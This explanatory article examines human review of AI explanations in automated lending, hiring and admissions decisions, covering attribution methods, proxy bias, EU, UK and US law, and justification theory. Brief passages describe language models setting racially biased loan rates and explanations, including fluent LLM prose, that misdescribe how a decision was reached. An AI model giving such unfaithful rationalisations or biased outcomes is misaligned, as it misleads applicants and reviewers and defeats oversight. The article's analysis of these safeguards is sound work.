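# Human Review of AI Explanations as a Safeguard Against Biased Automated Decisions

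## Automated decisions, explanations and human review

Human review of AI explanations is a proposed safeguard against biased automated decisions. A computer system decides, or recommends, whether someone gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. The organisation using the system produces an explanation of how the system reached that result. A human reviewer then judges whether the reasons given justify the decision, and can reverse it if they do not.

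Human review of AI explanations is a form of what regulators call human oversight. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Judging a system's explanations is one way to evaluate its decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes meaningful human involvement (review by someone with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome) as a primary safeguard in legal and policy frameworks in the United Kingdom and elsewhere. The paper adds that a growing body of research casts doubt on the reliability of this safeguard.

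*Beyond Explanation* (2026), which argues for a legal right to test automated decision systems, gives scale as the reason automated decisions need a special procedure, even though human officials can also be biased and opaque. An algorithm applies the same rule to thousands of people, so one flaw is repeated across many decisions, but the repetition also leaves a pattern that an investigator can check. A lawyer can't cross-examine an algorithm as they could an official. But when an algorithm produces a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80, someone can change one input and see whether the outcome changes, which is rarely possible with human judgment.

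### Black boxes and readable models

Some decision systems are simple enough for a person to understand. A lender may, for example, multiply each fact about an applicant by a fixed weight and add up the results. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, a study of credit scoring under EU law, Górski (2026) calls such models interpretable because a person with some training can follow how age, income and debts become a score.

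A black box is a system whose workings a person cannot follow, either because its owner keeps them secret or because it has too many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A large neural network can be a black box even without secrecy, because an engineer could print out every multiplication that led to a refusal and the printout would still be too long for anyone to check.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) favour readable models for critical decisions. They also point out that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be hard to find, and may not exist, particularly where the inputs are text or images. If a lender keeps a black-box model, the reviewer depends on an explanation that comes from outside the model.

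### What a reviewer receives

Take an invented loan refusal, with invented numbers. A model estimates the risk that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay, as a number between 0 and 1. It refuses the loan at 0.50 or above. One applicant scores 0.60, and the reviewer receives this breakdown:

| Item | Effect on the score | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recent defaults | +0.15 | 0.45 |
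| Low income | +0.10 | 0.55 |
| Postcode | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Stable job | −0.07 | 0.60 (refused) |

The baseline is the model's average score across a set of applicants, and each further line raises or lowers this applicant's score from there. This kind of breakdown is called a feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, work through a similar credit case with SHAP, a widely used attribution method whose calculations come from game theory.

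The same refusal could be explained to the reviewer in other ways. If the model is simple enough to read, its formula serves as the explanation, and the reviewer can inspect the weights directly. A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have reversed the result, such as "had your income been higher, you would have got the loan". Górski distinguishes changes an applicant can make, such as cancelling a credit card, from changes nobody can make, such as becoming five years younger. A language model can also write out reasons in prose and answer an applicant's follow-up questions, but its fluency is not evidence that the reasons it gives are the ones that affected the score.

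That last worry extends beyond language models to feature attributions. These are post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the decision by approximating the system. A faithful explanation identifies the factors that actually produced the system's output, but an approximation can match the decision while misdescribing how the system reached it. Babic and colleagues illustrate this with LIME, a method that fits a simple straight-line model around a single case. Because the line approximates the system only near that case, it may match the system for one refused applicant and fail for the next. They regard the result as a rationalisation. The EDPS is less dismissive and treats such methods as practical aids to oversight, though not as a full substitute for a readable model.

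Explanations also differ in scope. The loan breakdown is local because it concerns one applicant. A global explanation describes how the system behaves across all applicants, for instance by averaging the size of each input's effect. A reviewer who sees only local explanations may find each one unremarkable and never learn that the postcode weighs heavily in the lender's decisions overall.

### How bias enters

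The postcode is the line in the breakdown that ought to make a reviewer stop. Defaults and income bear on repayment in an obvious way, whereas a postcode does so only through the people who happen to live there. It is also large enough to matter. Without its 0.12 the items add up to 0.48, which is below the cut-off, while without the 0.10 for low income they add up to 0.50, still a refusal. (Striking out a line does not prove what the model would have produced for someone at another address. It does tell the reviewer what to ask.)

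The postcode may be a proxy, which is a permitted input that carries information about a protected characteristic. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as sex or ethnic origin, on which the law forbids or limits unequal treatment. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), an analysis of US law, describes a hypothetical lender of this kind, whose model relies heavily on zip code, and calls zip code a strong proxy for race. Inputs other than addresses can also be proxies. The experiments in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) had language models set interest rates from a credit score and an indirect sign of race, such as a link to Howard University, a historically Black university. The rates differed by race, although nobody had told the models the applicants' race.

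Bias can also come from the records developers use to build a model. If past loan officers turned down good applicants from one group, a model that learns from their decisions will tend to repeat them. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged something similar about Earnest Operations, a student lender, in an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a document that settles a case without a trial. Earnest had allegedly built one model on variables that people chose arbitrarily, then designed another at least partly to replicate the resulting decisions. One input was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the office said penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Earnest denied the allegations and agreed to pay $2.5 million, as the office reported in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). Even a readable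 model can be biased if nobody tests it. The model that used the college default rate was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had picked by hand, so opacity can hardly have been the main problem.

Poor data on some groups is harder to spot. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimated that credit scores were substantially less precise for low-income and minority mortgage applicants than for others. More recently, Sargeant and colleagues traced the same problem in AI-assisted lending to past discrimination and under-representation, which can leave some applicants with thin or noisy credit histories and make predictions about them less certain. An attribution may not reveal this. Even if every line in the loan breakdown is accurate, the total of 0.60 could be a much less reliable estimate for this applicant than for another.

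The bias is not always in the direction a reviewer expects. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited 79,251 personal loans from a US online platform that approves and prices loans without human intervention and excludes race and gender from its model. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk accurately, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return, so an unusually profitable group is probably paying too much. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year, against 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They traced these gaps to the model, which overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers.

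The audit calls for some caution because its data contained estimates of race and gender rather than recorded facts. The lender also withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues tested a stand-in model they had trained on the same inputs. Even so, the finding counts against trying to remove bias by deleting the protected characteristic. They found that adding race and gender to the model would have corrected the errors, and that US fair lending law forbids it.

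### Explanation and justification

If the breakdown is faithful and the postcode did add 0.12, the reviewer knows something about how the refusal came about but still has to decide whether it was acceptable. That requires a justification, meaning reasons that show a decision to be acceptable under a stated standard, whether or not they produced it. Tajouri and colleagues distinguish an explanation, which succeeds when its recipient understands the process, from a justification, which succeeds when the recipient can find even an unfavourable decision legitimate.

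Explaining how a model reached a decision is different from justifying the decision. "Your postcode raised your score" may be true without justifying anything. "We do not lend to people with recent defaults, because they are likely to end up with debts they cannot pay" is a respectable justification, but a lender could offer it even if the model had ignored the defaults. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company that automatically rejects job applicants from outside an affluent neighbourhood, saying it wants to support the local economy. That reason sounds public-spirited but may conceal a wish to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants.

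Some philosophers think justification matters most. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, hold that understanding why a decision is correct serves people better than openness about how an algorithm works. Babic and colleagues compare the reviewer to an appeal judge, who examines the trial judge's written reasons without asking what actually motivated the decision. The comparison is weakest when the concern is bias, because a biased decision can come with impeccable written reasons. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, and their approach would also examine how outcomes differ across groups. For a reviewer looking for discrimination, a postcode's hidden influence on a refusal seems closer to a bribe than to a harmless private motive.

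Reviewers must also weigh reasons against one another. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that a very high salary may seem enough to justify a loan until substantial debt or an unstable job history outweighs it. A reviewer who weighs these factors by instinct will treat similar applicants differently. Organisations therefore need a standard of justifiability, meaning written tests that a reason must pass before the reviewer upholds the decision.

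### Where the review takes place

A lender can limit the model to recommending a refusal, which takes effect only if a human reviewer reads the explanation and agrees. The EDPS considers oversight at this stage the most consequential because the reviewer can still prevent the harm. This is also the stage where the reviewer is most likely to be swayed by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong. In a later survey of the research, Sargeant and colleagues report that explanations can make people more willing to accept a model's output, whether or not it is correct. If a reviewer agrees mainly because the system recommended the refusal, the decision is in effect automated.

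Review on appeal begins when an applicant contests a refusal that has already taken effect. The reviewer can then consider facts that were not among the model's inputs, such as that the defaults date from a short illness and that the applicant has since repaid everything. But an appeal reaches only people who object, and applicants who do not know that a postcode counted against them have little reason to. The volume of appeals is also a problem. Tajouri and colleagues report around 23,000 formal appeals a year against decisions made through Parcoursup, the French national platform for university admissions. A single department may receive another 500 to 1,000 informal ones, and some universities have come under pressure to answer these with automatically generated standard replies, so an applicant who asks for human review of an automated decision may get a second automated answer.

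In the remaining arrangement, the reviewer examines a sample of decisions afterwards. Organisations use this when they make too many decisions to check each one. The EDPS warns that the harm may already have happened by then, that people outside the sample may have no immediate route to redress, and that errors may go unnoticed if the system performs badly for one subgroup. However, a sample lets the reviewer compare many cases, which neither of the other arrangements easily allows. With a few hundred well-chosen files, a reviewer might find that applicants from a certain postcode fare worse than otherwise similar applicants from elsewhere.

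A human review can be no better than the reasons the reviewer receives. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, Earnest employees who manually rejected applicants had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu. Versions of the menu left out educational inputs that the models used, and when the real reason was missing, employees chose another. Earnest later deployed a model to generate the reasons automatically. When that model failed to give a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the underwriting model had to work out why it had declined the application.

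So whether a reviewer would protect the applicant who scored 0.60 depends on whether the explanation is true (the postcode did push up the score), whether the reasons are good enough to refuse a loan, and whether the reviewer will notice when they are not.

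## What the law requires of explanations and reviewers

When a model refuses someone a loan, the applicant's rights depend on the jurisdiction. In the EU, the applicant can usually demand both an explanation and a human reviewer. In the United States, federal law entitles the applicant to the main reasons for the refusal but not to human review. British law now lets lenders automate such decisions more freely, provided that they offer human review afterwards. Several of these rights apply only if no person was meaningfully involved in the decision, so lenders need to know what counts as meaningful involvement to determine their obligations.

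### The GDPR's rule on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, took effect in 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union treats this right as a ban in principle, so it protects even people who never invoke it.

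The ban does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The invented lender can therefore have a reviewer decide before any refusal takes effect, which keeps the decision outside Article 22, or it can automate the refusal under one of the exceptions and provide a reviewer on request.

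Article 22 can still apply to a decision that a person reviews. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 call for a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's result without influencing it does not meet this standard. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), took the same position in draft guidance of March 2025. The trade news site PPC Land (2026) reports that, under the draft, reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use that authority when a case warrants it.

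The EDPS goes further, advising organisations to presume that a decision is automated where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, and to arrange their oversight accordingly. It offers this as practical advice and disclaims any legal interpretation. As an example of oversight without authority, it cites the UK exams regulator, Ofqual, which used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

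Under the 2018 guidelines, the lender's refusal would probably still be an automated decision, even with the reviewer's name on it, if the reviewer saw only the score of 0.60 and the recommendation to refuse, or needed a manager's permission to depart from that recommendation.

### When another company supplies the score

Lenders often buy their scores from credit agencies, which raises the question of whether the lender or the agency made the decision. The Court of Justice answered this question in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023). A lender had refused someone credit after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a large German credit agency. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made their own decisions.

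The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, the agency would owe no explanation, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

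So if an outside agency had produced the 0.60 score, and the lender's staff followed such scores nearly every time, Article 22 would apply to the agency. The Court did not set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong. A lender that claims its staff use their own judgment will need records of cases in which they departed from the score.

### What an explanation must contain

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that fall under Article 22. Lawyers argued for years whether this meant an explanation of one's own case or only a general description of the system. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice ruled that she could demand an explanation of the procedure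 and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result.

The Court also ruled that a company cannot meet the duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person how much a change in their data would have altered the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, though the Court did not call it that. If the company objects that the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law may not rule out disclosure in every case that involves a trade secret.

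The words "actually applied" suggest that a post hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would not meet the requirement, however plausible or readable it is. For the loan, a good answer would name the defaults, the income and the postcode, and state what score the model returns when the lender changes one of them and runs it again.

Courts and regulators have begun to act on these rulings. According to PPC Land, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain how it calculates individual scores, and an Austrian decision two months earlier found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 of the GDPR. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) consulted on a draft about the right to an explanation, covering how specific an explanation must be and how far trade secrets can limit it. In a survey that the AP had just published, almost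 40% of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a person to step in.

### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far came in August 2026, when the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions it had taken between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud, such as a needless detour to raise the fare. It also acted against drivers with low customer ratings, sometimes permanently, according to the AP. The AP found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about how it made those decisions.

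The case began in France, where 171 drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL. The case moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. According to PPC Land, the summary of the decision does not divide the fine between the two breaches, and Uber has since stopped the practice.

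Uber has appealed and disputes some of the facts. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company maintains that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. It also calls the fine disproportionate, since it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

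Even if the fine stands, it settles little about inadequate review, because the AP's complaint was that there had been no review. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The AP therefore did not need to decide how long a reviewer must spend on a case or what the reviewer must see. According to a law-firm commentary in the National Law Review, a nominal review or routine approval of the system's recommendation would probably not be enough. This inference fits the 2018 guidelines, but the AP made no such finding.

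Recruitment may provide a better test. On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, chose automated decision-making in recruitment for its coordinated enforcement action in 2027. Authorities that volunteer will examine how employers that screen candidates with automated tools respect candidates' right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and their related right of access. Many employers will presumably answer that a recruiter makes the final choice, and the authorities would then have to judge how much the recruiter actually does.

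### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. At present a company that relies on the contract exception must show that automating the decision is necessary, which is hard if a person could have made it. The proposal would let the company automate the decision even if a person could make it. It would also rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moves the provision away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

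The rewrite has not become law, and it has met resistance from member states in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, found that a draft Council compromise appeared to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure. In June the Czech industry confederation, SP ČR (2026), published a paper criticising the Council's text, including on Article 22, so business groups seem to have read the draft the same way.

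The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists several amendments to the GDPR in that position, none of them to Article 22, but it is a summary and may leave things out, so it is weaker evidence than the legal text. Negotiations start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the two institutions settle on a text, organisations must comply with Article 22 as it stands.

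PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the Commission's wording. That may be true, but Uber would still have needed a contract, a law or the drivers' consent to cover the deactivations. The proposal also keeps the paragraph that guarantees human intervention in contract and consent cases.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems as well as for decisions. It classes some uses as high-risk, including credit scoring, recruitment and admission to education. Under Article 14, the company that develops a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign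 oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, and the decision significantly affects someone who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can obtain from the organisation a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be solely automated. If the lender's reviewer scrutinised the 0.60 properly and then refused the loan, the applicant could not use Article 22 but could still use Article 86. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, and it does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

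The high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but a separate part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Unlike the proposal on Article 22, that part is already law. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring and recruitment tools, from 2 December 2027. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, as InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) reports. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it is debatable whether it applies sooner. A cautious lender would be ready to give Article 86 explanations now, especially as it owes similar ones under the GDPR.

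The Act may do little against bias. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, examine three hopes for human oversight: that people will correct a system's bias, answer for its mistakes, and consider circumstances it ignores. They read Article 14 as covering discrimination, since its stated purpose includes preventing risks to fundamental rights. But they conclude that the Act only partly puts these hopes into practice.

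Corrêa and colleagues object to how the Act divides oversight duties between the developer and the organisation using the system. They find too little in it about how that organisation should arrange oversight internally, and nothing about how long oversight should last. They also warn that explanations can make people rely on a system too much. The Act addresses such over-reliance, known as automation bias, mainly by requiring that overseers can remain aware of it. A developer could meet that requirement with an on-screen warning, and the reviewer might still keep agreeing with the system. Corrêa and colleagues nevertheless consider oversight better than none, at least from a regulator's point of view.

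EU lenders also face a more specific rule under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. When an assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review of the decision. These rights apply even if a person also took part in the assessment.

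### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without relying on a narrow exception. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

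In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not list what a reviewer needs, such as information, competence, time or authority. Ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

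Under the British test, a lender does not have to provide these particular safeguards if its reviewer plays a meaningful part before the refusal. Otherwise, the lender must offer the applicant a reviewer afterwards, and that offer would be pointless if the reviewer merely confirmed the score.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22, but for decades it has required lenders to provide reasons for credit refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses credit, the notice must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

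The official commentary on Regulation B also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender actually considered. This requirement for faithful explanations predates most of the models now in use. Earnest allegedly gave its staff drop-down menus that omitted some of the real reasons, which would not meet the requirement. But the commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and neither the Act nor the regulation provides for a human reviewer.

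California's privacy regulations define human involvement more exactly than the British Act does. The person involved must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Businesses must comply with them from 1 January 2027.

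Where the rules apply, people can ask how the system used their information and what part its output played in the decision. They can also opt out of the automated process, although in many cases a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Many borrowers will get less from these rules than they might expect, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

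California has also passed a law on employers' use of automated decision systems. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 7, a bill on the same subject that would have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. The enacted text of SB 947 determines employers' duties, which may differ from those described in the many commentaries on SB 7.

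Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It gave people a right to appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one, SB 26-189. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and keeps the right to an explanation of an adverse decision and to human review.

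### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Explanation owed | Reviewer's required powers | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Authority and competence to change the decision, using all relevant data | Human intervention and a right to contest; complaint, court action and compensation |
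| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | Use of a high-risk system, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Competence, training and authority; ability to disregard or reverse the output | Complaint to a regulator; no right to a new decision |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | The assessment, its logic and its effect on the decision | Review of the assessment and the decision | Request for review by the lender |
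| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | No list in the Act | Representations, human intervention and a right to contest |
| US federal credit law | Refusal of credit or other adverse action | Specific principal reasons | No reviewer required | Damages claim or action by a regulator |
| California privacy rules | Significant decision in which technology replaces or substantially replaces a person | How the system used the person's information and how the business used the output | Ability to interpret the output, analyse other information and change the decision | Opt-out or, in many cases, human appeal |

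For a lender that works across borders, the least demanding policy to use everywhere would be to have a competent person with real authority review each refusal. That would take many decisions outside the GDPR's ban and California's rules. The lender would still have to explain its decisions, because the AI Act, the Consumer Credit Directive and US credit law all require explanations even when a person decides.

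### What counts as a good enough reason

Tajouri and colleagues argue that regulations require explanation and oversight but rarely specify what counts as a sufficient justification. The postcode in the invented refusal provides a test of this. Suppose the lender tells the applicant, accurately and in plain words, that the postcode pushed the total over the cut-off. Suppose also that a trained reviewer with full authority looked at the file and let the refusal stand.

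The lender's explanation does well in almost every jurisdiction. It describes what the model actually did, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires, and names a main element of the decision under Article 86. In the United States, the lender could list the postcode among its principal reasons without explaining why it counted. The reviewer also appears to meet the tests of competence and authority. None of these provisions determines whether a postcode is an acceptable reason to refuse someone a loan.

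However, some rules can exclude a reason altogether. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A postcode does not easily fit that description. Regulation B lets a lender use an applicant's age in a scoring system only under certain conditions, including that the system is statistically sound. The GDPR requires personal data to be processed fairly, and discrimination law has its own test of when a lender may justify a practice that disadvantages a protected group. These rules help a reviewer much less in weighing permitted reasons against each other, such as two old defaults against three years in a stable job.

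A right to contest a decision is of little use if nobody knows on what grounds a challenge should succeed. If an applicant argues that using a postcode is unfair and the lender replies that it predicts default, Article 22 gives the reviewer no way to choose between them. There is a case for leaving the grounds open, because the GDPR covers loans, job applications and drivers' accounts, and no single text could specify in advance what would justify a refusal in all of them. Rules for one sector can be more precise, as the Consumer Credit Directive shows.

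Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about explanations and the right to challenge decisions for *Two Means to an End Goal*. They note that the GDPR provides for explanations but gives no guidance on how to turn its provisions into system requirements. Policy texts generally leave open whether an explanation should cover one case or the whole system, and whether it should come before or after the decision.

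The experts also discussed a real system that the French family benefits agency uses to flag possible welfare fraud among 13 million households. It is a logistic regression, a model simple enough to read, but civil society groups still alleged that it discriminated against marginalised people. The experts stressed that explanations and appeals are ineffective if the policy behind a system is flawed.

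In practice, the law leaves each organisation to write its own standard of justifiability. If an organisation has no such standard, two reviewers can disagree about whether using the postcode is justifiable, even when both have the competence and authority the law requires.

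## Setting the standard that a reason must meet

The simplest instruction a lender could give its reviewers is to uphold a refusal if the reason for it is reasonable. Suppose a bank does this. A reviewer opens the file of a Black applicant with a credit score of 680, whom the system refused because the bank requires at least 720. The next file belongs to a White applicant with a score of 640, whom the system refused because the bank requires at least 660. The first minimum is cautious, but both are reasonable, so the reviewer upholds both refusals without noticing that a White applicant with 680 would have got the loan.

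The question "Is this reasonable?" is too vague because it combines several questions. If a bank gives an applicant's credit score of 680 as its reason, a reviewer might take the question to mean whether the bank may use credit scores at all, whether 680 is the applicant's real score, whether the score alone should decide the matter, or whether the bank treats other people the same way. Two reviewers who answer differently can't tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the rule. A usable standard has to separate these questions, and before writing one, an organisation must decide what sort of reason it is looking for.

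### Motivating and normative reasons

Philosophers distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action whether or not anyone acts on it. Babic and colleagues give the example of a man who fears he has caught a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains his donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

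An explanation tries to report the causes of a model's output, which play a part similar to motives, though a model has none. Babic and colleagues argue that only the normative reasons matter when someone judges an automated decision, and that even a true account of the causes would not be enough to earn trust. They imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs. It weighs all the proper factors correctly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this algorithm would have a reason to distrust it. People trust paracetamol, on the other hand, although nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the regulators behind it.

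Some philosophers go further and hold that a system whose decisions are justifiable need not be transparent at all. Their best argument concerns proxies. A model usually relies on something correlated with the feature that makes a decision correct, and rarely on the feature itself. One American health-care algorithm, for example, used patients' expected medical costs as a proxy for medical need, although Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same expected costs. Reading the code would have shown an inspector how the algorithm estimated costs, but not whether a hospital should base its decisions on them.

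On this view, the remedy for the bank with two cut-offs is to audit the reasons it gives across many files. Auditors would find both 660 and 720 without looking inside the model, and the bank could not defend using both.

### The appeal court and its critics

The comparison between a reviewer and an appeal judge is meant to show that people already judge important decisions without asking what caused them. According to Babic and colleagues, the appeal judge in many American appeals accepts the trial court's findings of fact and looks for legal errors in the written reasons. The appeal judge may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too favourable to the police, but this makes no legal difference. Several lines of reasoning can lead to the same ruling, and judges may not know what actually led them to it.

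In discrimination cases under the framework that the US Supreme Court set out in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), a worker first presents evidence that suggests discrimination, and the employer then gives a legitimate reason for what it did. The worker can still win by showing that this reason is a pretext, meaning a cover for the real one. For example, persistent lateness is a good reason to dismiss someone, but if the employer overlooked the same lateness in everyone else, a court may infer that lateness was not why it dismissed this worker.

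Courts that review government agencies also pay attention to where a reason came from. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit from shares they bought during its reorganisation. The Commission relied on principles from earlier court decisions, but the Supreme Court found that those principles did not support the refusal. The Court would not uphold the order on a better ground the Commission might have used, because it judges an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. An organisation does roughly what *Chenery* forbids agencies and their lawyers to do if it uses a model to refuse someone and then has a second program write the most persuasive justification it can.

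*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is even harder to fit with the appeal-court comparison. The Commerce Secretary had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court accepted that he had the power to ask the question and that the evidence before him could support doing so. But the record showed that he had decided to add the question first and looked for a rationale afterwards. The Court therefore sent the decision back, even though the stated reason would have been adequate if it had been genuine.

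Neither case gives courts a general licence to search for motives. The Commission later reached the same result on new grounds, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947. In the census case, the Court stressed that judges should rarely look behind an official's stated reasons. So Babic and colleagues describe the ordinary practice correctly. But courts make exceptions when there is evidence that a respectable reason hides a different one, which is when a reviewer checking for bias is most needed.

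They argue that reviewers should examine outcomes as well as stated reasons. They imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. The policy can stand if the White patients really are sicker, but it loses much of its justification if doctors are missing signs of illness in Black patients. Reviewers can find out which is true without knowing what anyone was thinking.

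Checking outcomes would catch the bank with two cut-offs, but it requires many comparable cases, and even a clear pattern cannot establish whether the bias changed the result for one applicant. It would also miss causes that leave no pattern anyone would look for. Drivers of red sports cars are not a protected group, so the organ allocation algorithm could keep penalising them while giving well-written medical reasons. Babic and colleagues think that people who learned about the penalty would be right to withdraw their trust, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that causes do not matter. They also concede in a footnote that a justification is worse to the extent that it misleads.

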